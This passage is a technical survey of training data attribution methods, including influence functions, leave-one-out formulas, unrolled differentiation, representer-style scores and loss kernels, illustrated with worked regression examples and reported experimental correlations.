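The scores so far measure how training steps on a point change the model. Another approach is to measure how the trained model would differ if the point had been given slightly less weight or left out. The influence function gives the effect of a tiny change in the point's weight, and this effect is symmetric if it is measured on a loss. Removing the point is a larger change, and its effect is asymmetric even in linear regression.

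### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from robust statistics. Let L be the total loss over the training data, and suppose that the model has reached the minimum of L, where ∇L = 0. Now multiply the loss of training point i by 1 + ε. The weights move to a new minimum, where

∇L + ε·∇ℓ(i) = 0

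The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of L. For a small change Δw in the weights, ∇L goes from zero to about H·Δw. To first order in ε, the condition becomes H·Δw + ε·∇ℓ(i) = 0, so

Δw ≈ −ε·H⁻¹·∇ℓ(i)

The loss at x changes by ∇ℓ(x)·Δw. Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

influence of i on the loss at x = −∇ℓ(x)·H⁻¹·∇ℓ(i)

Removing i means setting ε to −1, which reverses the sign. (Koh and Liang use the average loss rather than the total, which gives the same estimate for removal.)

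This score is symmetric between the test and training points. It has a loss gradient on either side of H⁻¹, both taken at the same weights, and H is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. If L is strictly convex, as Koh and Liang assume, H⁻¹ is also positive definite, so the negated score is a kernel on labelled examples.

If we measure the output at x instead, the test side loses its loss derivative:

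influence of i on the output at x = −ℓ′(i)·S(x, i), where S(x, i) = ∇f(x)·H⁻¹·∇f(i)

The score is asymmetric even though S is symmetric. As with a single training step, the ratio of the scores in the two directions equals the ratio of the loss derivatives.

Koh and Liang tested what each part of the formula contributes, using a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every other image harmful, because pixel values, and therefore the dot products of images, are never negative. With the inverse Hessian, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image. Koh and Liang interpret H⁻¹ as the "resistance" of the other training points. If a gradient points in a direction where the data vary little, the weights can move a long way without raising the loss on those points.

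The Hessian of a model with a million weights has a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never compute it in full. They use an iterative method to find H⁻¹·∇ℓ(x) for the test point, then take the dot product with each training gradient. Because H is symmetric, they can apply the inverse once, to the test gradient, instead of to every training gradient. If the iterative method stops early, its error depends on the gradient it started from, so the computed scores may be slightly asymmetric.

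### Removing a point from a linear regression

Take the model f(x) = wx with half the squared error as the loss. Point a has input 1 and label 3, and point b has input 2 and label 1. The best fit to both is w = 1, where the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction is −2 at a and 1 at b. The Hessian of the summed loss is 1² + 2² = 5.

| | Remove a, observe b | Remove b, observe a |
|---|---|---|
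| Fitted w | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 3 |
| Output at the observed point | 2 → 1 | 1 → 3 |
| Change in output, first-order estimate | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Change in output, actual | −1 | +2 |
| Change in loss, first-order estimate | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Change in loss, actual | −0.5 | −2 |

The influence function estimates that removing either point, *a* or *b*, changes the loss on the other by −0.8. In fact, removing *b* lowers the loss on *a* four times as much as removing *a* lowers the loss on *b*, so the estimate understates the first effect and overstates the second.

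The asymmetry comes from the difference between reweighting a point slightly and removing it. Neither the optimiser nor the path of training can explain it, because the model here is linear, the loss has a single minimum, and the fit is exact.

### The leave-one-out formula

For linear regression, the effect of removing a training point has an exact formula. Removing point i is equivalent to changing its label to f₋ᵢ(i), the output at i of the model f₋ᵢ fitted without that point. The relabelled point has zero loss and zero gradient under f₋ᵢ, so f₋ᵢ is also the best fit to the full dataset with the new label.

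Relabelling is easy to analyse because the fitted weights are linear in the labels. Raising the label of training point i by 1 raises the output at x by S(x, i). The output at i rises by S(i, i), which is called the leverage of i and written h(i). If the leverage is 0, the label of i has no effect on the model, and if it is 1, the model reproduces the label exactly.

Let d be the size of the label change, f₋ᵢ(i) minus the old label. This is also the error at i of the model that never saw i. It equals the old error, ℓ′(i), plus the change in the output at i, which is h(i)·d. Solving d = ℓ′(i) + h(i)·d gives d = ℓ′(i)/(1 − h(i)), and so

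change in f(x) from removing i = S(x, i)·ℓ′(i) ÷ (1 − h(i))

The first-order estimate is the same expression without the division. In the example, a has leverage 1/5 and b has leverage 4/5. Removing a therefore changes the output at b by −0.8/0.8 = −1, and removing b changes the output at a by 0.4/0.2 = 2, as in the table.

Write Δ for this change in output. The change in loss at x is then

ℓ′(x)·Δ + ½Δ²

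This differs from the symmetric estimate for two reasons. First, the removed point's leverage changes the estimate from −0.8 in both directions to −1 in one and −4 in the other. Second, the squared term, which grows with the removed point's residual (the model's error ℓ′(i) on that point), adds 0.5 to the first and 2 to the second, giving −0.5 and −2.

Two points' residuals can even make their effects on each other opposite in sign. Suppose a model outputs the same number for every input, so that its best fit is the average label. Three points a, b and c have labels 6, −1 and −5, so the model outputs 0. All three have leverage 1/3, and the influence function estimates that removing either a or b lowers the other's loss by 2. But removing a moves the output to −3, past b's label, which raises b's loss by 1.5, while removing b moves the output only to 0.5, which lowers a's loss by 2.875.

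Both sources usually shrink as the dataset grows. In a linear regression without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of weights, so with 10 weights and 10,000 examples the average leverage is 0.001. Unusual examples can still have high leverage, and these are often the ones an investigator wants to find.

The first-order estimate is very inaccurate when a model has enough weights to fit every label. Suppose f(x) = wx again, with a single training point (input 1, label 3) and a small penalty of 0.005·w², which the derivation also allows. The fitted w is 2.97, so the residual is only −0.03. Removing the point would lower w to 0, a change of −2.97, but the influence function predicts a change of −0.03. The point's leverage of 0.99 makes its residual small, which makes the estimate small too, even though the model's output depends entirely on that point.

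Koh and Liang found another failure in a linear support vector machine. The hinge loss is two straight lines that meet at a corner, so its second derivative doesn't depend on how close a point is to that corner. The influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing points. Replacing the corner with a smooth curve raised the correlation between its estimates and the results of retraining to 0.95 over the 100 most influential points for one misclassified image.

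### The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis

Exchanging the roles of two points is straightforward when both are in the training data. A test point is not in the data, so it can't be removed. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, use addition instead. They define two quantities:

- Train-to-test influence is the loss on the test points after training on all the training data, minus their loss after training without a given training source.
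- Test-to-train influence is the loss on that training source after training on all the training data plus the test points, minus its loss after training on the training data alone.

A source can be a single example or a group. The hypothesis is that the two quantities are correlated across training sources.

Ko and colleagues show that the influence function and TracIn's checkpoint form give the same estimate for both. This follows from the symmetry of those scores, so it doesn't establish that the actual effects are equal. The regression example shows how far the actual effects can differ when a and b remain the training data and we add a test point t with input 1 and label 0.

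| Training source | First-order estimate, both directions | Train-to-test influence | Test-to-train influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.40 | +0.375 | +0.347 |
| b | −0.40 | −4.00 | −0.278 |

The two directions nearly agree for a but differ by a factor of 14 for b. Removing a point divides the first-order change in output by 1 − h(i), which can be close to zero. Adding a test point divides it by 1 + h(t), where h(t) = S(t, t) uses the Hessian before the addition, so the change can only get smaller. The two quantities therefore differ more when leverage is high.

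Ko and colleagues measured the correlation in two settings. In the first, they trained logistic regression with a deterministic method, compared single training points with single test points, and averaged the results over the 10 test points with the highest loss. In the second, they trained a small convolutional network with random batches. The influence of a single point in this network often varies between runs by more than its own size, and averaging over enough runs would have taken too much compute. They therefore gave half of the training images wrong labels, sorted the data into 30 groups with the share of wrong labels rising from 0% to 100%, and compared each group with a set of correctly labelled test images. In the table, the Pearson correlation shows how closely the values follow a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only the rankings.

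| | MNIST | FashionMNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Pearson | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.967 |
| Logistic regression, Spearman | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Convolutional network, Pearson | 0.964 | 0.975 | 0.855 |
| Convolutional network, Spearman | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

(One figure caption gives 0.885 instead of 0.855 for the network on CIFAR-10.)

The correlations are high, but correlation does not measure differences in scale. If test-to-train influence were always a tenth of train-to-test influence, the correlation would be 1. A high correlation is enough to rank training points, which is all Ko and colleagues need, but it does not justify using one influence to estimate the size of the other.

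The result for the network is also narrower than it looks, because the groups differ mainly in how many wrong labels they contain. Removing a mislabelled group should help on clean test images, and adding clean images should raise the loss on a mislabelled group. Both effects can therefore track the share of wrong labels even if they don't match for ordinary pairs of examples. The correlation also depended on the setup. On CIFAR-10, the Pearson correlation was 0.75 when 20% of the labels were wrong and 0.97 when 30% were. With half the labels wrong, it was 0.69 for the smallest set of test images.

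Most influence scores need a gradient for every training example, and computing a gradient takes longer than computing an output, up to 11 times longer for the vision model that Ko and colleagues tested. Their method, Forward-INF, is faster because it takes a few gradient steps on the test points only, then computes each training example's loss before and after those steps. By default, the steps increase the loss on the test points, because training further on points the model already fits would change it little. Forward-INF ranks the training examples whose loss rises most as the most influential.

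With a single short step, Forward-INF is to first order the same as TracIn with one checkpoint, and it uses no inverse Hessian. Yet when copies of test images had leaked into the CIFAR-10 training data, Forward-INF still ranked the copy first in every case, compared with at most 45% for influence functions and 6% for TracIn. Ko and colleagues tested this on only 20 test images, and finding an exact copy is easier than ranking examples that merely resemble the test image.

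### What influence functions estimate in deep networks

The influence function's derivation assumes that training ends at a unique minimum. Deep networks usually have many minima, and developers often stop training before reaching one. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or it may have negative eigenvalues, in which case the score is no longer a kernel.

The common repair has two parts. The Gauss–Newton matrix, G, replaces the Hessian and leaves out the second derivatives of the network itself. It cannot have negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the network's outputs. Adding a small damping term λ to each diagonal entry then makes the matrix invertible. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* is one of the works that use this form, which gives the loss influence

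−∇ℓ(x)·(G + λI)⁻¹·∇ℓ(i)

where I is the identity matrix. The repair preserves the symmetry of the score, but it changes what the score estimates.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between this estimate and the result of retraining into five parts. The first arises because retraining starts from the initial weights, while the estimate describes a change near the trained ones. The second comes from damping, which keeps the weights close to their trained values. The third arises if training stopped early, because retraining then also includes the effect of training for longer. The other two are errors from the first-order approximation and the iterative solver. In experiments on regression, images and text, the first three parts accounted for most of the difference.

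Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions answer a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Start from the trained weights and find new weights that minimise the sum of three terms:

1. the average change in the outputs on the training data, measured by a Bregman divergence, which for half the squared error is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs;
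2. minus the loss on point i, multiplied by ε;
3. λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained weights.

The model becomes worse at i while its other behaviour changes as little as possible. The trained weights minimise this objective exactly when ε is zero, even if they don't minimise the training loss.

Bae and colleagues tested this account by removing 20 random training images, one at a time, and comparing the estimated changes in test loss with three alternatives. The table gives the Pearson correlations for networks trained on MNIST.

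| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Koh and Liang had earlier reported a correlation of 0.86 between influence estimates and retraining results for a convolutional network. But that network had only 2,616 weights, they started retraining from the trained weights, and they checked only the 100 most influential points.

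This account is now common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents it as a response to the original formula's poor performance, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence for this different object. The formula is exact for an infinitesimal ε but gives a first-order estimate of the effect of removing a training point entirely.

A good match between influence functions and the PBRF doesn't show that the PBRF is worth knowing. Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF's unusual objective is tailored to be close to influence functions. Bae and colleagues reply that many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't need the exact effect of retraining. That is reasonable for those uses, but someone who claims that a model would have behaved differently without a document needs to know the effect of retraining without it.

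Swapping the roles of two points doesn't change the first-order estimate of the PBRF's effect on a loss, but it does change the actual effect. In the regression example without damping, the PBRF is the same as leave-one-out retraining, so the changes in loss are again −0.5 and −2.

### Unrolling a training run

Another approach is to differentiate through the training run itself. Suppose that every step on point i uses a slightly smaller gradient. This changes the weights after the first such step, and each later step modifies the change. For training on one point at a time, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give a rule that amounts to

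new response = (I − η·Hₛ)·old response + η·∇ℓₛ(i)

The response is the change in the model's weights per unit reduction in the weight on training point i. Hₛ is the Hessian of the loss used at step s, and the last term appears only if that step uses i. The dot product of the final response and the test point's loss gradient at the final weights estimates how much removing i from the run would change the test point's loss.

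This target is asymmetric because the training gradients come from throughout the run, while the test gradient comes from its end. The earlier run took one step on a (input 1, label 1) and then one on b (input 2, label 6), with a learning rate of 0.2, and ended at w = 2.44. Unrolling estimates that removing a would raise b's loss by 0.09, while removing b would lower a's loss by 3.23. If the model had instead reached the minimum at w = 2.6, the influence function would estimate that removing either point lowers the other's loss by 0.51.

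Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if the learning rate shrinks suitably and training converges to a local minimum, the unrolled response converges to the influence function, apart from a possible component in directions where the loss is flat. The effects of early steps fade, and the later steps all use gradients from near the final weights. In a model with one weight, learning rate η and Hessian H, the effects of a repeated gradient g add up to η·g·(1 + (1 − ηH) + (1 − ηH)² + …). This sum equals g/H, which is how the inverse Hessian enters the influence function.

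The theorem allows non-convex losses but requires the loss gradient of training point i to have no component in the flat directions. If the test point's loss gradient also has no component in those directions, the limit is symmetric for losses. In a small regression experiment, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90% late in training.

Storing or recomputing the Hessians for a long run is expensive. SOURCE, a method that Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each. For a single weight, a segment of training time t then contributes

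(1 − e^(−Ht))/H × training gradient

and each later segment shrinks this contribution by its own factor of e^(−Ht). With one segment, and all gradients taken at the final weights, the loss score is symmetric. With several segments, the training gradients come from different parts of the run, and the score is generally asymmetric, like the unrolled effect it approximates.

### Attribution to a distribution of models

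Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the initial weights and the batches are random. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat training as drawing one model from a distribution. They define a point's distributional influence as the difference between the distributions of some measurement with and without the point in the data. One can compare the averages, the variances, or the whole distributions.

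The choice of how to measure influence can change which points matter. In a one-dimensional regression, removing one training point shifted the average prediction at a test input more than removing any other point did. Removing the point next to it shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much more variable across runs.

From this perspective, low correlations with leave-one-out retraining are weaker evidence against influence methods than they seem. Removing one example from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of trained models, so comparing a few runs mostly measures noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", and show a case in which common methods approximate the distribution well. Noise may explain part of the scatter in the correlations that Bae and colleagues report, but continuing from trained weights still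 differs from retraining from scratch.

Averaging over runs does not make the target symmetric either. The linear regression has no randomness, so its average loss changes are still −0.5 and −2. Some measures of the difference between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance, give the same value if the distributions with and without the training point are swapped. This does not imply that exchanging the training point with the test point would leave the value unchanged.

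### Training the finished model further

People who download a model often have neither its checkpoints nor the means to retrain it. Wei and colleagues argue that in this setting one should measure how sensitive the given model is to a training point, since one can't measure what the point contributed to the original training. Their standard is to train the finished model further, once with all the data and once without point i, and subtract the first result from the second. The subtraction removes the effect of the extra training. They also average over the random order of the data.

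Whether this target is symmetric depends on how long the extra training lasts. In the table, training starts from w = 1 in the regression example and uses infinitely small steps.

| Further training time | Change in b's loss without a | Change in a's loss without b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.038 | −0.040 |
| 0.1 | −0.28 | −0.36 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −1.73 |
| Until convergence | −0.50 | −2.00 |

Early in training, the two effects are nearly equal, as they are for a single small training step. With longer training, they approach the leave-one-out effects. If the measured quantity is an output instead of a loss, the two effects are asymmetric from the start.

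The expression for a SOURCE segment also suggests when each type of score should work. When the time t is short, (1 − e^(−Ht))/H is about t, so the plain gradient dot product is the right approximation. When t is long, the expression approaches 1/H, which gives the influence function. Both scores are symmetric for losses, so symmetry is no help in choosing between them.

Wei and colleagues compared both types of score with the results of further training on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of film-review sentences. They left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. Hessian-based scores did not show the decline described earlier for first-order scores. They sometimes matched the results better with more training, but never as closely as the first-order scores did at their best. Every method matched much less well on the images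 and text than on the tabular data.

The match improved in all cases as Wei and colleagues averaged over more seeds. DataInf uses second-order information in its formula but behaved almost exactly like a gradient dot product. Using the inverse Hessian therefore does not always improve the scores, at least when the target is a modest amount of further training. Other studies favour Hessian-based scores, but Wei and colleagues point out that those studies allow retraining or access to checkpoints, and so measure a different target.

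## Ways to make a score symmetric, and what each costs

For a small training step, loss influence is already symmetric, but it needs a label for the test point. Output influence doesn't need that label, but it is asymmetric. Getting a score that is symmetric and needs no test label, or a true kernel for grouping and mapping data, requires changing what the score measures. This may not matter if the score is used to measure similarity, but the new scores usually no longer correspond to the model's actual output.

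### Averaging the two directions

The most obvious way to make an influence score symmetric is to average the influence of a on b with the influence of b on a, since swapping a and b doesn't change the average.

The earlier linear model has weights (1, 1) and is trained with a learning rate of 0.1. The point a = (1, 1) has label 3, and the point b = (2, 0) has label −1.

| | Column for a | Column for b | Sum |
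|---|---|---|---|
| Output influence on a | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Output influence on b | 0.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Averaged score for a | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Averaged score for b | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

A step on both points at once lowers the output at a by 0.4 and the output at b by 1.0, so the original scores add up correctly. The averaged scores imply that the output at a stays the same and the output at b falls by 1.4. Averaging preserves only the total over the whole matrix.

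The averaged matrix is not positive semi-definite either, because it has a negative entry on its diagonal. Averaging can never fix this, because the test for two points depends on the off-diagonal entries only through their sum, which averaging leaves unchanged. A matrix can fail the test even when its diagonal is positive. The two copies of an image with different labels gave a matrix with rows (1.3, 3.1) and (1.3, 3.1). Its average has rows (1.3, 2.2) and (2.2, 3.1), and multipliers of −2 and 1 still give −0.5. One could set the matrix's negative eigenvalues to zero, but then each pair's score would depend on which other points were in the matrix.

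Averaging also requires a label for the test point, because half of the score describes the effect that training on that point would have had. When the influences in the two directions have opposite signs, their average describes neither. For example, influences of +2 and −12 average to −5.

### Normalising the gradients

The label-free influence of Charpiat and colleagues divides the tangent kernel by Θ(a, a), which belongs to only one of the points. They obtain a symmetric measure by dividing by the lengths of both gradients instead:

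cos(a, b) = Θ(a, b) ÷ √(Θ(a, a)·Θ(b, b))

This is the cosine of the angle between the two output gradients. It is also the geometric mean of the two asymmetric influences, with the sign of Θ(a, b). In the example, those influences are 1 and 0.5, so the cosine is √0.5, or about 0.71. Cosine similarity needs no labels, and it is a kernel because it is the dot product of two unit vectors.

The cost is all information about size. To first order, a training step on i changes the output at x by

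−η·ℓ′(i)·cos(x, i)·(length of ∇f(x))·(length of ∇f(i))

and the cosine is only one of these factors. The input c = (10, 10) has a cosine of 1 with a = (1, 1), which is also a's cosine with itself. But for equal loss derivatives, a step on c changes the output at a ten times as much as a step on a does. Cosines therefore do not add up to a prediction or to a change in one.

For a fixed test point, dividing by the length of the test gradient rescales every score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking of the training points, whereas dividing by the length of each training gradient can. Anyone who only wants a ranking could therefore divide by the training gradient's length alone, which gives the same order as the cosine but an asymmetric score.

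Normalising loss gradients instead of output gradients also removes the size of the loss derivative. In a single-output model, only its sign remains, much as in lpNTK. This prevents badly fitted examples from dominating every list, a problem with TracIn, but it also hides that training on those examples moved the model furthest.

### Fisher kernels

Both the dot product and the cosine depend on how the weights are scaled. Suppose the linear model stores its first weight as v₁ = w₁/10 and multiplies it by 10 before use. The model's outputs are the same, but the first entry of every gradient is ten times as large. The tangent kernel of a and b rises from 2 to 200, and their cosine rises from 0.71 to 0.995.

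Real networks have this freedom too. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, the network's outputs do not change but its gradients do. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) conclude from such symmetries that the size of an individual weight or gradient is not always meaningful.

The Fisher kernel removes this dependence. It applies to models that assign probabilities to data, and compares gradients of the log-probability:

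Fisher kernel(z, z′) = ∇log p(z)·F⁻¹·∇log p(z′)

The Fisher information matrix F is the average product of ∇log p and its transpose, with labels drawn from the model's own probabilities. It measures how much the gradients typically vary in each direction. If a change of units rescales the gradients, F rescales to match, and its inverse cancels the effect.

The Fisher kernel is symmetric because the Fisher information matrix F is symmetric, and positive semi-definite because F⁻¹ is. When the loss is the negative log-probability, the kernel's two gradients are loss gradients with their signs reversed. The kernel is then an influence function with the opposite sign and F in place of the Hessian. For a softmax classifier, F equals the Gauss–Newton matrix up to a constant factor if both use the training inputs.

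A score that ignores the units of the weights shares the limitations of influence functions. It needs a label at the test point. At a minimum of the training loss, the training gradients cancel, so the scores for any test point add up to zero instead of to the model's prediction at that point. The score also no longer describes a training step, because gradient descent does depend on the units of the weights.

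The inverse also may not exist. Adam and colleagues note that neural networks of virtually any architecture are "singular", meaning that F is not invertible at some settings of the weights. Adding a damping term gives an invertible matrix, but because the term treats all weights alike, it also brings back some dependence on their units.

### Fitting a kernel machine to the network

Another option is to approximate the network with a simpler kernel machine and explain that instead. Training point i then contributes αᵢ·k(x, i) to the kernel machine's output.

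Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, study all scores of this form. They call αᵢ the global importance of a training point and k(x, i) its local importance for the query. The attribution is asymmetric even though the kernel is symmetric. The influence of a on b divided by the influence of b on a equals α_a/α_b, just as the ratio for a single training step equals the ratio of the loss derivatives.

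They derive this form from a list of axioms, and one of the axioms shows which asymmetries a single weight per point can explain. For any cycle of training points, the product of the influences in one direction must equal the product in the other. With three points:

(a on b)·(b on c)·(c on a) = (c on b)·(b on a)·(a on c)

Scores of the form αᵢ·k(x, i) always pass, because both products contain the same three weights and the same three kernel values.

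Output influence summed over a whole run can give different products in the two directions around a loop of three points. Suppose a resembles b and c only early in training, when all three loss derivatives have size 1. Points b and c resemble each other only later, when b's loss derivative is still 1 but c's has fallen to 0.5. If every nonzero tangent kernel value between different points is 1, all the influences between them are 1 except that of c on b, which is 0.5. The product of the influences is 1 going from a to b to c and back to a, and 0.5 going the other way.

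No choice of weights can make these influences symmetric. Points a and b have equal influence on each other, so they need equal weights, and the same is true of a and c. But the influences between b and c require b's weight to be twice c's.

Another axiom requires that if one point has no influence on a second, the second has none on the first. It has to exempt points with no influence on themselves, such as those the model already fits perfectly, because training on other points can still change its output there.

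A further axiom requires every determinant of a matrix of scores to be nonnegative, to ensure that k is positive semi-definite. Taken literally, this is too strict. The determinant for a single point is its score on itself, so the axiom forbids negative weights. The theorem of Tsai and colleagues allows negative weights, and their methods produce them whenever training lowers an output.

### Choosing the weights

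The axioms leave open where the weights come from. Tsai and colleagues compare three sources:

- They fit a kernel machine to the network's outputs, with a penalty of strength λ. The weight on point i is then −1/(nλ) times the derivative of the fitting loss at i, where n is the number of training points.
- They skip the fit and use −ℓ′(i) at the end of training.
- They add up −ℓ′(i), multiplied by the learning rate and divided by the batch size, over all the steps that used i.

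Of the versions tested, only the fitted weights give scores that are guaranteed to sum to a known output, which is that of the fitted kernel machine. This equals the network's output only if the network is itself a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training points. Otherwise, the kernel machine approximates the network.

The experiments tested the scores on small convolutional networks trained to separate two classes, with about 6,000 training examples in each. For each score, up to 10% of the training data was removed, starting with the examples that most lowered a test prediction according to that score, and the network was retrained. The table gives the average rise in the prediction score, so higher is better. Two of the datasets contain images, one contains toxic and harmless comments, and one contains news articles.

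| Kernel and weights | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxicity | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Final tangent kernel, fitted weights | 1.88 | 2.27 | not tested | not tested |
| Final tangent kernel, loss derivatives at the end | 2.41 | 2.81 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| Final tangent kernel, loss derivatives summed over training | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Initial tangent kernel, loss derivatives summed over training | 3.18 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 1.81 |
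| TracIn with checkpoints | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |

The fitted weights did worst of the three, although they have the best guarantee about what the scores add up to. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the loss flattens by the end of training, which makes late gradients less informative. Summing the loss derivatives over training retains information about how much each point mattered earlier.

With these summed weights, one fixed symmetric kernel did better than TracIn on three datasets, although TracIn uses a different kernel at each checkpoint. TracIn did better on AG News and MNIST, but the margins of error overlap. Much of the useful information about training history therefore seems to fit into a single number per training point. The choice of kernel still matters, since the initial kernel gave weak results on CIFAR-10 and the two text datasets. However, these networks were small,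 and a test that removes up to a tenth of the data gives little evidence about single pairs of points.

### Tangent-kernel surrogates

In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) examine how closely such a kernel machine matches the network it approximates. They wanted to explain predictions on new, unlabelled data, so they could not use scores based on the test loss, which requires labels.

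Their main kernel is a normalised tangent kernel for classifiers. For each class, they take the dot product of the two inputs' raw-score gradients, add up the results, and divide by the lengths of the two full sets of gradients. They then train a kernel machine on the network's own training set. For class c, its score from training point i to query x is

W(c, i)·k(x, i) + b(c)/N

where W(c, i) is a weight for each class and training point, b(c) is a constant for the class, and N is the number of training points. The scores add up exactly to the surrogate's raw score for class c. The last term gives each point an equal share of the constant, even a point with nothing in common with the query. It affects the size of the scores but not their ranking.

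The kernel is again symmetric, but the attribution is not, because the weight belongs to the training point. The weights here come from fitting the surrogate to the training labels, whereas Tsai and colleagues fit their surrogate to the network's outputs. Weights fitted to the labels show how a kernel machine would use each example, which may differ from how the network used it.

Engel and colleagues measure faithfulness with the Kendall rank correlation, τ, between the probabilities that the network and the surrogate give to the correct class. τ is the share of pairs of test examples that both models put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, so the two models ordered roughly 85% to 94% of pairs the same way.

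Other kernels were also tried on an image network (ResNet18) and a language model (BERT). "Shared mistakes" measures the extent to which the network and the surrogate misclassify the same examples in the same way.

| Kernel | τ, ResNet18 | τ, BERT | Shared mistakes, ResNet18 | Shared mistakes, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised tangent kernel | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The same, not normalised | 0.66 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
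| The same, normalised and compressed | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Activations from several layers | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer activations | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives the first BERT figure as 0.78.) The test accuracy of all these surrogates was within about 0.6 percentage points of the networks' accuracy, so equal accuracy is poor evidence that a surrogate works like the original. The normalised tangent kernel has the highest τ for both networks. But it doesn't score highest on shared mistakes, where the last-layer kernel does best for BERT, so which surrogate is most faithful depends on the measure.

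Normalising clearly helped the surrogate match the network's ranking of test examples, but it may also have spread each explanation over more training examples. Engel and colleagues never saw a few training examples dominate a prediction, and they warn that showing only the top examples could mislead. They attribute this spread to the normalisation, and the unnormalised kernel gave a different distribution of scores. The finding therefore describes this surrogate, and the network itself may rely on fewer examples.

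Another experiment used the symmetric kernel without the weights. The investigators put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabelled those images as a single target class, so that the square later made the model predict that class. They flagged a test image as poisoned if at least three of its five most similar training images were poisoned. With the normalised tangent kernel, this caught every poisoned test image, and 99.99% of the flags were correct. With last-layer activations, it caught 51%, and fewer than 2% of the flags were correct. Similarity was enough because the investigators were looking for a shared feature and did not need to know how much each example had contributed.

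The full kernel took 389 hours to compute for ResNet18 and 1,200 hours for BERT on one GPU. Compressing each gradient to 10,240 numbers by random projection cut this to 67 and 22 minutes, respectively, with only a small loss of faithfulness.

### Covariance of losses over nearby weights

The loss kernel of Adam and colleagues doesn't use gradients in its definition. It varies the trained weights in ways that keep the training loss low and records whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together:

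K(z, z′) = covariance of ℓ(z) and ℓ(z′) over random weights w

The probability of drawing weights w is proportional to exp(−β·L(w) − (γ/2)·|w − w*|²), where L is the total training loss and w* is the trained model's weights. A larger β keeps the loss lower, and a larger γ keeps w closer to w*. In practice, Adam and colleagues draw the weights by taking noisy gradient steps from w*.

Covariance is symmetric. It is positive semi-definite because c²·K(a, a) + 2cd·K(a, b) + d²·K(b, b) is the variance of c·ℓ(a) + d·ℓ(b), and a variance cannot be negative.

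This score is closely related to the influence function. If the training loss is roughly quadratic around a minimum at w*, the random weights have covariance matrix (βH + γI)⁻¹. Treating each loss as linear in the weights then gives

K(z, z′) ≈ ∇ℓ(z)·(βH + γI)⁻¹·∇ℓ(z′)

which, up to a constant, is the damped influence function with its sign reversed. The damping is γ/β.

In the regression example of removing a point, the influence function gave an estimate of −0.8 in both directions. With β = 1 and γ = 0, the random weights have mean 1 and variance 0.2, and the covariance of the two losses is −0.72. The covariance differs from −0.8 because it also includes the curvature of each loss, but it is still the same in both directions, while the actual effects of removal are not.

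### The Bayesian influence function

The loss kernel extends a method that Kreer and colleagues proposed in 2025 for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data. Adam and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on the earlier method, describe the kernel as a generalised version of the negative of that method's score.

The link between influence and covariance takes one step to derive. Adding ε times the loss on training point i to the total loss multiplies the probability of each w by exp(−β·ε·ℓ(i)), apart from a constant. Weights that do badly on i become rarer. For any quantity q that depends on the weights, the average therefore changes at the rate

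−β × covariance of q and ℓ(i)

If q is the loss at x, this score is −β times the loss kernel, so it is already symmetric. If q is the output at x, the score doesn't need a test label, but it is asymmetric because it pairs an output with a loss. The choice between an output and a loss has the same effect here as it does for a single training step.

The Bayesian version avoids inverting a Hessian, but it replaces the trained model with an average over many similar models. The score doesn't depend on the order of training or on which steps used training point i.

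### What the loss kernel found

Adam and colleagues first tested the loss kernel on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. In theory, the covariance between two tasks should be zero if they use entirely separate weights and the loss is a sum of one part for each task. For 10,000 inputs, the covariances between addition and division were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. A two-dimensional map of the inputs showed one cluster for each task and a small third cluster for divisions of zero.

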